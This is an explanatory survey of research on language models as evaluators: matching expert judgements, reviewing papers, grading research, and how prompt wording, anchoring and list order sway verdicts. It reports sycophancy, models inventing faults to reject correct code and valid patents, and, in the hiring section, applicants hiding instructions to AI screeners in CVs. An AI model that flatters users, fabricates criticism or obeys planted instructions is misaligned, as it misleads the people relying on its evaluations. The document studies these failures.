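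Doctors at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used very clear criteria to grade a chatbot's replies to surgical patients. Two doctors classified 1,285 replies by whether the question was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot had handled it correctly and safely, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same replies, giving it the criteria as a series of steps, with examples and approved medical guidance. Gemini chose the doctors' category for 93.1% of the replies (kappa 0.852), but it passed 35 of the 357 that the doctors had found wrong. The chatbot also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the grader may have shared some of its weaknesses.

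Economic policy is at the other end of the range. Since 2011, panels of leading economists have voted on statements about trade, taxes and regulation, with options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, put 885 of these statements to 15 models and counted how often each chose the economists' most common vote. Gemini 3.0 Flash did so 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6% and Grok 4.1 45.2%. The models did worse on recent statements, but most of that decline disappeared once the researchers allowed for how divided the economists were.

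When economists are divided on a question, a model that misses their most common vote is not necessarily wrong. If 40% of them agree with a statement and the rest are spread over the other options, a model that answers "uncertain" matches a sizeable minority. The economists themselves chose the most common vote only 52.4% of the time. Overconfidence is a more serious fault. The models reported an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10, compared with the economists' 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell noticeably when the economists were divided, but Grok 4.1's hardly changed. An analyst who reads one confident answer from such a model cannot tell from it that the profession is split.

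### Writing the whole recommendation

Kumar and colleagues gave the models a finished text and a fixed question, but an executive deciding whether to enter a new market needs the model to work out which considerations matter and recommend what to do. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 413 tasks that 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote from cases they knew first-hand. Each expert also wrote a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

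Two experts marked each answer without knowing where it came from. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and marked it against the checklist. A task counted as solved if the average score was at least 3 and the answer met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the tasks, the question's author also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts marked the same way.

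| Source of the answer | Tasks solved | Average score (1 to 5) | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 tasks) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

Much of the gap between the experts and Fable 5 comes from the checklist. The experts had an unfair advantage there because they wrote the checklists as well as the ideal answers, so they knew what the markers would look for. On general quality, where that knowledge helps less, the experts scored 4.33 and Fable 5 scored 4.14. Markers still ranked the expert's answer above every model's answer 74% of the time, which suggests a real difference in quality, although the markers could also see the checklists when they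 ranked the answers.

The tasks were also designed to be unusually hard for AI. Authors had to rewrite each one, about 30 times on average, until another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This favours questions whose essential points models tend to miss, so Fable 5 might score higher than 56.9% on an executive's ordinary questions. The experiment still shows that a fluent, well-organised answer can omit something an experienced manager considers essential.

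When two markers ranked the same pair of answers, they agreed on which was better about two-thirds of the time, where guessing would give half. An AI grader, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual markers about 73% of the time. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the AI's more extreme scores (it gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 and Mistral Large 2.72), but this measure depends only on the order of the answers, which spreading out the scores does not change. A simpler explanation is that the AI made fewer random errors than any one marker, like the error-free rater in the grant example. If so, it could be good for ranking models but still poor for deciding whether a particular answer is acceptable, where an inflated score does harm.

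*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in law and finance. The researchers, at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks on matters such as whether to litigate or arbitrate. Each task had 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, with up to ten marks for an essential point, one to three for a useful extra, and deductions for harmful or irrelevant content. Of the 20 models tested in late 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did best. The top scores were 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law, falling to 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the tasks. The researchers chose that half by where the models scored worst, so low scores there were inevitable. Newer models did consistently better than older ones.

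The models made inaccurate judgements and also reached correct conclusions without showing enough reasoning for a professional to check. Web search did not reliably help. On the hard legal tasks, it raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. The researchers attribute the losses to answers that relied on outside sources and did not coherently answer the question.

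Professionals can agree on what good advice should contain and still disagree about whether a particular answer contains it. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the PRBench criteria as valid, but when two experts used the criteria to mark the same answers, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.589. An AI grader, o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603.

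### The same verdict by another route

A model can also match experts' judgements without following the process they use. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Llama (3.1 405B and 4 Maverick). The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose staff assess outlets on factual accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

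The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were worse at recognising reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly classified 35% of reliable outlets as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%.

The researchers then gave the models only each outlet's web address. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false findings, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, so the homepage barely helped it. When asked for keywords that explained their verdicts, models often linked reliable outlets with "local news" and unreliable ones with "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on word associations and patterns from training, whereas a human rater would apply explicit standards.

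The keywords are weak evidence for this, since a model's stated reasons may not have affected its verdict. The test with web addresses is stronger evidence, but an experienced editor who knows newspapers' reputations could also rate many of them from their names alone. Following a human procedure doesn't guarantee a good result either. Fifty volunteers without special training examined Italian news sites step by step, and their verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

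An essay in Scientific American treats the model's different route to a verdict as a defect in itself because a model has no beliefs to check against the world, which is much the same reason Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc gave. Someone who just needs to know which outlets to trust may care about the route only if it leads to errors. It will do so when the sign the model relies on no longer correlates with reliability.

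Some of the errors Loru and colleagues found fit this description. The models more often misjudged reliable outlets as unreliable when the outlets leaned right. The researchers suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so a sound conservative newspaper can share vocabulary with a conspiracy site. An analyst who looked up the newspaper's owner and corrections policy would not make that mistake. GPT-4o mini also had trouble with borderline cases, calling outlets unreliable 75% of the time when a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, gave them medium credibility.

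Change over time would also help show whether a model is recalling published opinion or assessing the evidence. A respected newspaper, for example, may keep its name and style while its standards fall after a new owner dismisses its editors. Gürdal and Torul tested for a related weakness by comparing errors on economic questions from just before and just after the models' training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors jumped after the cutoff, as they would if it had been recalling published opinion, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not. Both models are old and their results differed, so anyone relying on a current model would have to test that model.

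An AI that judges by surface signs such as tone can still agree closely with experts on average, because those signs usually accompany the quality being judged. A better test than average agreement uses cases where they don't, such as careful reporting in inflammatory language and invented stories in sober prose.

### Reviewing papers and grading research

Scientific peer reviewers look for errors in proofs and experiments, where there is a right answer. They also judge whether a paper is new and important enough to publish, which experts disagree on. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI for peer review.

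The largest experiment was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose reviewers worked between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to their human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages: argument, presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The full set of reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per review. The AI reviews did not include scores or recommend whether to accept or reject a paper.

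In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. But respondents also found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. In written comments on the pilot, the most frequent complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

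Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps partly because an AI review could not recommend rejecting their paper. Among the reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. That combination is good for a second opinion, but only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

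In a separate test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the reviews, Biswas and colleagues used a model to plant 783 flaws in published papers and counted how many the system caught. It found 76% of the flaws in correctness and 75% of those in the experiments, but only 45% of those in significance. Overall, the full system found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single request for a review without the five stages. The stage devoted to significance had detected 53% of the flaws of that type, but some never reached the final review, much as the models in Liu and Liu's experiment could quote a risk without acting on it. The test counted only planted flaws, so a review that also listed many imaginary ones would have scored no worse.

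AAAI-26 did not ask the AI which papers deserved acceptance. Mike Thelwall, who studies research evaluation, and others have tested the overall grades AI gives, using results from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that directs public research funding. According to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), the 2021 round will direct about £14 billion.

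Part of each department's result depends on a statement it writes about its research environment. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score these statements in 34 fields and compared its scores with the expert panels'. The correlation was above 0.7 in 14 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in 13 more. They also tried ChatGPT 5 in one field, where the correlation was 0.81.

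A correlation of 0.81 still allows serious mistakes. If departments' scores have a standard deviation of half a grade, predictions based on the model's scores would typically miss by about 0.3 of a grade (0.5 × √(1 − 0.81²)), enough to change how some departments rank. Correlation also ignores the general level of the scores, so a model could give every department a full grade too much and still reach 0.81. Kousha and colleagues thought even their strongest results were unlikely to justify delegating the task entirely. Interpreting the 0.81 also requires knowing how closely a second, independent panel would have agreed with the first. If the correlation between two panels would have been only 0.8, the model matched the first panel about as well as a second panel would have.

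Individual articles are harder to study because the assessment does not release their scores, so researchers use each department's average score instead. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) points out the weakness of this substitute and compares models with specialists at the University of Sheffield who had scored their own department's articles.

*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* also reports that ChatGPT's scores agree better with expert judgement when it reads only an article's title and abstract than when it reads the full text. Without the full text, the model cannot check the methods. It may be responding to the topic, the size of the claims and the way good researchers write, all of which can correlate with quality. But authors who know that a model will grade their abstracts can improve the abstracts without improving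 the research.

An assessment panel could use AI more safely by comparing the two sets of scores and rereading the statements on which they differ most. The panel would still award the grade, following the advice in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that people should keep authority over consequential decisions.

### When to rely on an answer that nobody can score

Agreement with experts describes how a model performs over many cases, but a lawyer considering one recommendation needs evidence about that recommendation. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose gathering this evidence by varying the question and seeing when the answer changes. They define *epistemic warrant* as the range of circumstances in which there is support for following a recommendation. Nobody can observe this range directly, so they estimate it with four tests.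 The table applies the tests to the dental clinics' choice between accepting the host's liability limit and negotiating a higher one.

| Test | Example for the clinics' contract | Category if the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Ask ten times in new conversations | No warrant |
| Reword the question without changing the decision | Reverse the two options, or ask which would be worse | No warrant |
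| Narrow the circumstances | Add that insurance would cover the whole loss, or none of it | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the circumstances | Ask about any small firm that stores customer data with a host | Basic warrant |

The first test a recommendation fails determines its category, and a recommendation that passes all four has strong warrant. If reversing the options changes the answer, the lawyer has no reason to rely on it. If the answer changes with the insurance, the advice may be sound, but the lawyer must find out what the policy covers. If it changes only for other kinds of firm, the lawyer can use it for the clinics but shouldn't reuse it for the next client.

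Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 everyday and professional choices with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations had no warrant in 25 cases and strong warrant in 36. Those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had no warrant in 81. A model's stated confidence could be badly misleading. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

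To test whether the categories were meaningful, the researchers compared them with ordinary people's choices. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's answer had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. But popular agreement is a weak standard: people were almost evenly split, for example, on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, a question that measurement could largely settle.

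Another test used 40 questions that specialists had already sorted into the four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fell into the specialists' category 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random sorting. When the specialists preferred one answer, every recommendation that passed the first two tests matched it. These results are encouraging, but the test had only 40 questions, each with just two options, whereas the clinics might also be able to encrypt the records, split them between two hosts or buy more insurance.

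The method's main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. For example, a model that always advised negotiating would pass every test in the table. The lawyer can guard against this by adding a version where the answer should change, such as a contract in which the host already accepts unlimited liability. If the model still recommends negotiating a higher limit, its consistency is not a reason to trust it.

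### Choices between values

All these methods assume that more agreement or consistency makes a recommendation safer to follow, which is not always true when people want different things. Ten surgeons may all advise an operation that offers a longer life but risks the loss of the voice, and a singer can refuse it without making a medical mistake. An AI that agrees with the surgeons gives the singer no further reason to accept, because the surgeons' kappa measures how similarly they weigh survival against speech, not how the patient should weigh them.

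Legal interpretation raises the same problem. Judge Newsom has suggested that language models could help find the ordinary meaning of a legal text, which treats meaning partly as a fact about how people use words. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that applying a legal term always involves a judgement about what ought to happen, and that crowdsourcing legal meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park. A model might correctly report that most people would call an electric wheelchair a vehicle. But common usage doesn't settle whether the ban should keep the wheelchair's user out, because that depends on what the town owes to people who cannot walk.

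Research funding involves such choices too. One reviewer may prefer a safe project that will probably produce a modest result, while another prefers a risky one that might transform the field. Training both reviewers, or a model, to score proposals alike would raise kappa by settling on one of these preferences. If the funder has not said how much risk it wants to take, whoever writes the scoring instructions decides for it. A model that reliably prefers safe projects would also pass Vardi and Sedoc's tests, but its consistency is not a reason for anyone else to share that preference.

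AI can still help by working out the consequences of each choice. For the clinics, a model could estimate the loss from a leak under each contract, show how the estimate changes with the insurance, and flag that patients would bear part of the harm. The owners might then accept the lower limit because the saving keeps a rural clinic open, even if every lawyer and model they consulted recommended negotiating.

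## How the wording of a request changes the evaluation

Suppose the clinics' lawyer drafts a letter arguing that a cap of twelve months' fees is too low for a company that holds patient records, then asks a model how strong the argument is. Most ways of wording that question hint at the answer the lawyer expects. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, models leaned towards opinions their users had stated, preferred candidates because of their place in a list, and rejected correct work more often when asked to explain its faults. These effects vary greatly between models, and a careful user can avoid some of them.

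### One argument, three requests

| Request | What it takes for granted | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| "Assess this argument." | The argument may be good or bad | The model's overall verdict, by whatever standard it applied |
| "Explain why this argument is weak." | The argument is weak | Objections that somebody could raise |
| "As opposing counsel, attack it." | An opponent will use the best objections available | What the host's lawyers might reply |

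The second request would produce a list of weaknesses for almost any letter, so the list is poor evidence that this one is weak. The third also produces objections, but everyone knows that an advocate's attack is one-sided, and the lawyer can use it to prepare. It misleads only if the lawyer, or a colleague who receives the answer without the question, reads it as a verdict. The problem with the first request is that it leaves open whether the letter has to persuade a court or just a sales manager.

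A model tends to supply what a request presupposes, partly because it predicts likely text and a request to explain a weakness is usually followed by an explanation of one. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that both human raters and models trained on their ratings frequently preferred an agreeable answer to a truthful correction. Other researchers dispute how much these preferences are to blame, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) indicates.

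A question can also mislead a model when there is no pressure to please the user. "Is the cap void because the host broke health privacy law?" assumes that the host broke the law, and the model may reason from that assumption. *FramingQA* (2026) tests this in law, medicine, finance and robotics by keeping the facts fixed and naming either the correct answer or a wrong one in the question. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. A lawyer who has no opinion on the matter can still slant the result by how they word the question.

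Developers tell their models to resist the influence of a request's wording. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood before the October 2026 revision, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and a model should not change its position just to agree. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks for honest opinions rather than ones the user wants to hear. It also distinguishes sincere statements from arguing a side at the user's request, so Claude can write the attack opposing counsel might make without endorsing it. Only tests can show how far the models follow these rules.

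### Judge Rodriguez's two requests

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge, is one of the few professionals who have published the exact wording of their requests to AI. He tried *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a Texas election case in which the Fifth Circuit later warned against outsourcing judgement to AI. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes the trial, which had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. About a thousand documents, including the testimony, the exhibits, the parties' briefs and his earlier orders, went onto a search platform made by the company Merlin.

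Rodriguez's staff could use the platform to find testimony and exhibits quickly without composing complicated searches, whereas the court's own filing system relies on keywords and cannot read many scanned documents. The platform's summaries also helped. It took seconds to explain how kerbside voting works in Texas, drawing on several witnesses and linking its statements to the transcript. An intern wrote a more focused summary from one witness's testimony on one day. Rodriguez thought the intern's summary would have been more useful in a finished opinion, and he used the platform's as a starting point for finding evidence.

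Texas had restricted paid canvassing in the presence of a mail-in ballot, and several groups argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The judge first asked the platform, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a legal opinion covering the parties, the history of the case, the effect of the restriction, the groups' right to sue and the merits of their claim. The model wrote 1,685 summaries of the uploaded documents and used them to compose a 12-page answer. He then asked the platform to draft part of a ruling, having already published his own on the same issue.

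Only two or three of the twelve pages were relevant. The others dealt with different parts of the election law and with groups that had not challenged this restriction, some of which were no longer in the case. The relevant pages were often superficial. For instance, they listed general ways in which "many organizational plaintiffs" had suffered harm, when the question was which of them could challenge this rule. The summaries may have left out some detail, as they did in Liu and Liu's experiment. Rodriguez's explanation was that witnesses had talked about several parts of the law at once, and that he had asked the tool to make legal connections that nobody had spelled out in the record.

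He concluded that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into the request. His second version asked for facts only, named five plaintiff groups and the defendants, and set out five headings. This time he got ten pages of specific and accurate testimony. One Houston group had cancelled candidate forums, a teachers' union had moved from canvassing to texts and phone calls, and a witness worried that offering someone tea or coffee might count as payment. (The Houston group was not among the five he had named, so even this request did not fully control the answer.)

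Much of the improvement came from naming the issues. But the last heading was also for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the groups' speech, although whether it had done so was in dispute. Another heading was for examples of witnesses' confusion about the law, and none was for testimony that canvassers had understood the restriction or carried on as before. The ten pages therefore establish that witnesses described these effects, but they are much weaker evidence that the law limited speech, because a request to show that the groups had carried on as usual might have produced an equally specific list.

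This did no harm in Rodriguez's experiment because he had already weighed the whole record and ruled. A judge who used the same wording before deciding would receive one side's evidence presented as findings. Rodriguez could have kept the useful part of the second request without the slant by asking, for each group, for any testimony that the restriction had changed its canvassing and any testimony that it had not.

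Rodriguez noticed another possible source of bias, the number of briefs each side had filed. The plaintiffs wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test of a law that restricts speech, while the state proposed a lower standard. Claude applied strict scrutiny, as Rodriguez had, but he suspected that it used the plaintiffs' standard "simply because they filed more briefs than the defendants". Uploading an equal number of briefs from each side and asking again would test this. If he was right, the documents supplied with a request can bias the answer as much as its wording can. When a model drafted questions for Ho and Martin, the questions followed the proportions of the parties' briefs, which is consistent with his suspicion.

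### Classifying grants with one sentence

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds scholarship and public education. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, sets out the court record of how officials chose which grants to cancel. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) also reports the use of ChatGPT.

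The endowment's staff first rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then reviewed the grants they had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's brief description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "yes" or "no" and use no more than 120 characters.

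Because the question included the words "at all", even a faint connection counted. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT said yes to a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. It also said yes to a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the project would shed light on "Jewish thought", and to a whaling museum, because the museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. A scholar reading the applications would have asked what each project was for, but the question did not mention purpose, and ChatGPT had only the spreadsheet descriptions.

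The judge wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that its user was looking for reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. Fox did testify that he wanted to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. But the prompt didn't define DEI, and the words "at all" set a very low threshold, which could explain many of the answers even if ChatGPT hadn't tailored them to its user. Running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and without "at all" would help to separate the two explanations.

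Fox called the answers an intermediary step, but the government could not identify any grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for cancelling it. When the endowment's acting chair objected to some of the cancellations, Fox and a colleague overruled him. In May 2026, Judge McMahon held the cancellations unlawful and rejected the argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Better wording would have removed the whaling museum from the list but would not have made the cancellations lawful, because the judge found that officials had punished a viewpoint and that DOGE had no power to end the grants.

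### Stated opinions and earlier scores

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put 42,000 questions to 14 models, large and small, and found that all of them were sycophantic, meaning that their answers shifted towards opinions in the request. The effect was strongest when the request presented the opinion as one the user shared with the model ("we think") and weakest when it attributed the opinion to another AI. Some of these shifts may be improvements, since a model can replace a wrong answer with the user's right one, but people who ask for an evaluation usually don't know whether the opinion in their request is right.

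*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) compares how much six models agree with a position when the request nudges them towards it and when it nudges them away. A score of zero means the nudge makes no difference. On moral questions about personal disputes, the average score was 0.13 for Claude Sonnet and 0.52 for a Mistral model. When the task was to say which of two answers was better, the lowest average was 0.25, for Claude Opus, and the Mistral model's was 1.35. The researchers think preferences are easier to sway because they are more ambiguous. If that is right, professional evaluations without a ground truth are the easiest to sway. Claude Haiku sometimes moved away from the suggested view instead, when a question on a contested topic assumed too much.

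A model's evaluation can depend on how an opinion in the request is phrased, as well as on whether one is included. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied AI judges that inspect the record of another system's work. When the researchers added a note about a possible fault, it influenced the judge far more if it asserted the fault than if it asked the judge to check. "Definitely" had more influence than "might", and a note attributed to an expert had more influence than one attributed to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as filler of the same length. A partner who requests a review and writes "clause 14 is definitely unenforceable" is therefore likely to sway the model much more than one who writes "check whether clause 14 is enforceable". A model may echo a doctor's first diagnosis in the same way.

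*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found *anchoring*, the pull of a first opinion or figure on a later judgement, in seven of eight models. These models gave lower marks when the request included information about an earlier round of scoring. GPT-4.1's marks fell by 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move a piece of work from the middle of the group to about the bottom quarter if marks follow a bell curve. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points on the marking scale, while Llama 3.3 70B's barely changed. The request also described the work as a revision, so the study cannot show how much of the drop came from the earlier score alone. An examiner who pastes in last year's feedback with this year's essay gives the model both the earlier judgement and the suggestion that the work is a revision.

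Lawyers have a further problem because clients rarely bring them neutral facts. In the simulated consultations of *DLawBench* (2026), models could take the client's account as their premise and then support it with real legal knowledge. The resulting analysis looks professional and contains no obvious flattery. If the clinics' owner says that the host "admitted" losing records, and the lawyer copies that word into the request, the model may base its advice on an admission the host never made.

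### Pass, score or rank

Asking for a score instead of a yes or no can also change the evaluation. In November, Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested this in hiring (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026). They started with an invented CV for each of 14 jobs in the Indian labour market, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones, which gave 210 CVs with known differences. Fifteen people from the relevant professions checked the jobs and the CVs. Four models that anyone can download (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged each CV 20 times.

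Scores out of 100 reflected the differences best, and yes-or-no decisions often hid them. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic CV an average of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. When asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the model answered yes for every version in every trial. A recruiter who asked only that question would not learn from the answer that one candidate lacked most of the job's requirements.

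The same score can mean different things depending on which model gives it. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, and found it was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A firm that changed models and kept its pass mark could therefore change who gets an interview. Asking whether each qualification was present, which is closer to retrieval, also produced different results across models. MiniMax-M3 noticed only 26% of the missing requirements, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

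Comparing candidates directly introduced an order effect. All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both tended to pick the weaker candidate when the stronger one came first. In lists of four, the best candidate did best when listed last.

The researchers also varied the names, comparing Indian surnames associated with protected castes with other surnames. They found no significant difference on average, but individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same qualifications. The average looks fair because some gaps ran the opposite way, but those gaps don't help an applicant who is rejected.

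Applicants have hidden instructions to AI screeners in their CVs. In one experiment, such instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Clearly marking which text was evidence and which was instruction cut the success rate to below 6%.

### When the request forces a choice

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, August 2026) examines whether models discriminate by region and academic seniority when they answer a professor's email. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a pilot, one researcher at a time asked for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. Every model approved every request, wherever the researcher came from.

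The models approved every request in the pilot, so the researchers could not measure a preference. In the main experiment, they let each model choose only one of two people, who differed only in whether their country was in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) or the Global South. Across both orders of presentation, Gemini chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude 80%, GPT-4o 75%, Llama 30% and Gemma 15%. A professor who can send an article to everyone who asks has no reason to rank them, so the instruction to choose one person brought out a preference that had no effect in the pilot.

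Whether that preference is a fault depends on what the professor values. The three larger models' choices depended mostly on national income. If the country in the Global South was ten times richer, their odds of choosing its researcher were nine to ten times lower. When both countries had equal incomes, their preference for the Global South was weak or absent. Helping the person with fewer resources is a defensible way to break a tie. The two small models favoured the Global North even at equal incomes, which is harder to defend. Models like these could run an email assistant on a laptop or phone.

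Order also mattered here, but in the opposite direction from the hiring study. Naming the person from the Global South first multiplied the odds of choosing them by 4.5, which would raise an even chance to 82%. For paywalled articles, Llama's rate of choosing them rose from 7–14%, depending on seniority, to 71–87%. Claude sometimes refused to choose, usually on the grounds that deciding by nationality would be discriminatory. Its refusal rate was 5.7% when the northern researcher came first and 1.0% when the southern one did.

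The effect of seniority varied with the resource requested. With four people to choose from, GPT-4o selected the doctoral student in all but one of its decisions. Claude usually did the same when the request was for an article, but it chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for a CV. Across all the models, undergraduates were chosen in 355 decisions, and the undergraduate was listed first in 353 of them. If the researchers had not varied the order, they could have mistaken this for a preference for undergraduates.

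### Invented criticism

Professionals who know about sycophancy often ask AI for harsh criticism. The lawyer Yule Guttenbeil gives AI his strongest documents and asks it to tear them apart. In Guttenbeil (2026), *Hallucinated scepticism*, he complains that "almost every time" the AI invents weak points instead of finding them. That is one lawyer's experience, but researchers have measured the same fault in AI reviews of code, where tests can show whether the code works.

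Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. The programs came from more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to answer only yes or no in one version of the request, add a brief explanation in a second, and explain and correct any fault in a third. The table gives the results for two of the models on one of the three sets of tasks.

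| Model and request | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and correction | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation and correction | 36.0% | 0.6% |

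None of these requests claimed that the program was faulty, yet asking for reasons was enough to make GPT-4o reject most of the correct programs, though it also stopped accepting faulty ones. On another set of tasks, asking for an explanation and a correction cut its wrong acceptances from 19 to almost none but added 267 wrong rejections. A hospital checking the software of an infusion pump might accept the extra rejections, while a company reviewing routine updates would waste days on them. The effect was much smaller in Claude, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs on all three sets when asked only for an explanation.

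When the models rejected correct programs, their reasons mostly sounded substantial. In nearly half, they alleged a mistake in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could check, and in 14% they relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. They rarely complained about style. Similarly, a model might tell a lawyer that a letter "fails to address" a legal test that does not apply to it.

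False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose ten of 100 programs are faulty. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would reject all ten when asked to explain and correct, but it would also reject about 66 of the 90 good ones, so only 13% of its rejections would be right. With the plain question, it would catch nearly as many faulty programs, and about 29% of its rejections would be right. Staff at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, describe the same problem in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026). Once serious failures had become rare in their product, even a 1% false alarm rate made the real failures hard to find among the false alarms.

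Models also invent faults in patent examination, which is closer to legal work. *PatRe* (2026) found that models over-scrutinised valid applications and invented defects to justify rejecting them. The rate of false allegations was 60.0% for the rule that a patent must define its invention clearly, and 47.6% for the rule that the invention must not be obvious.

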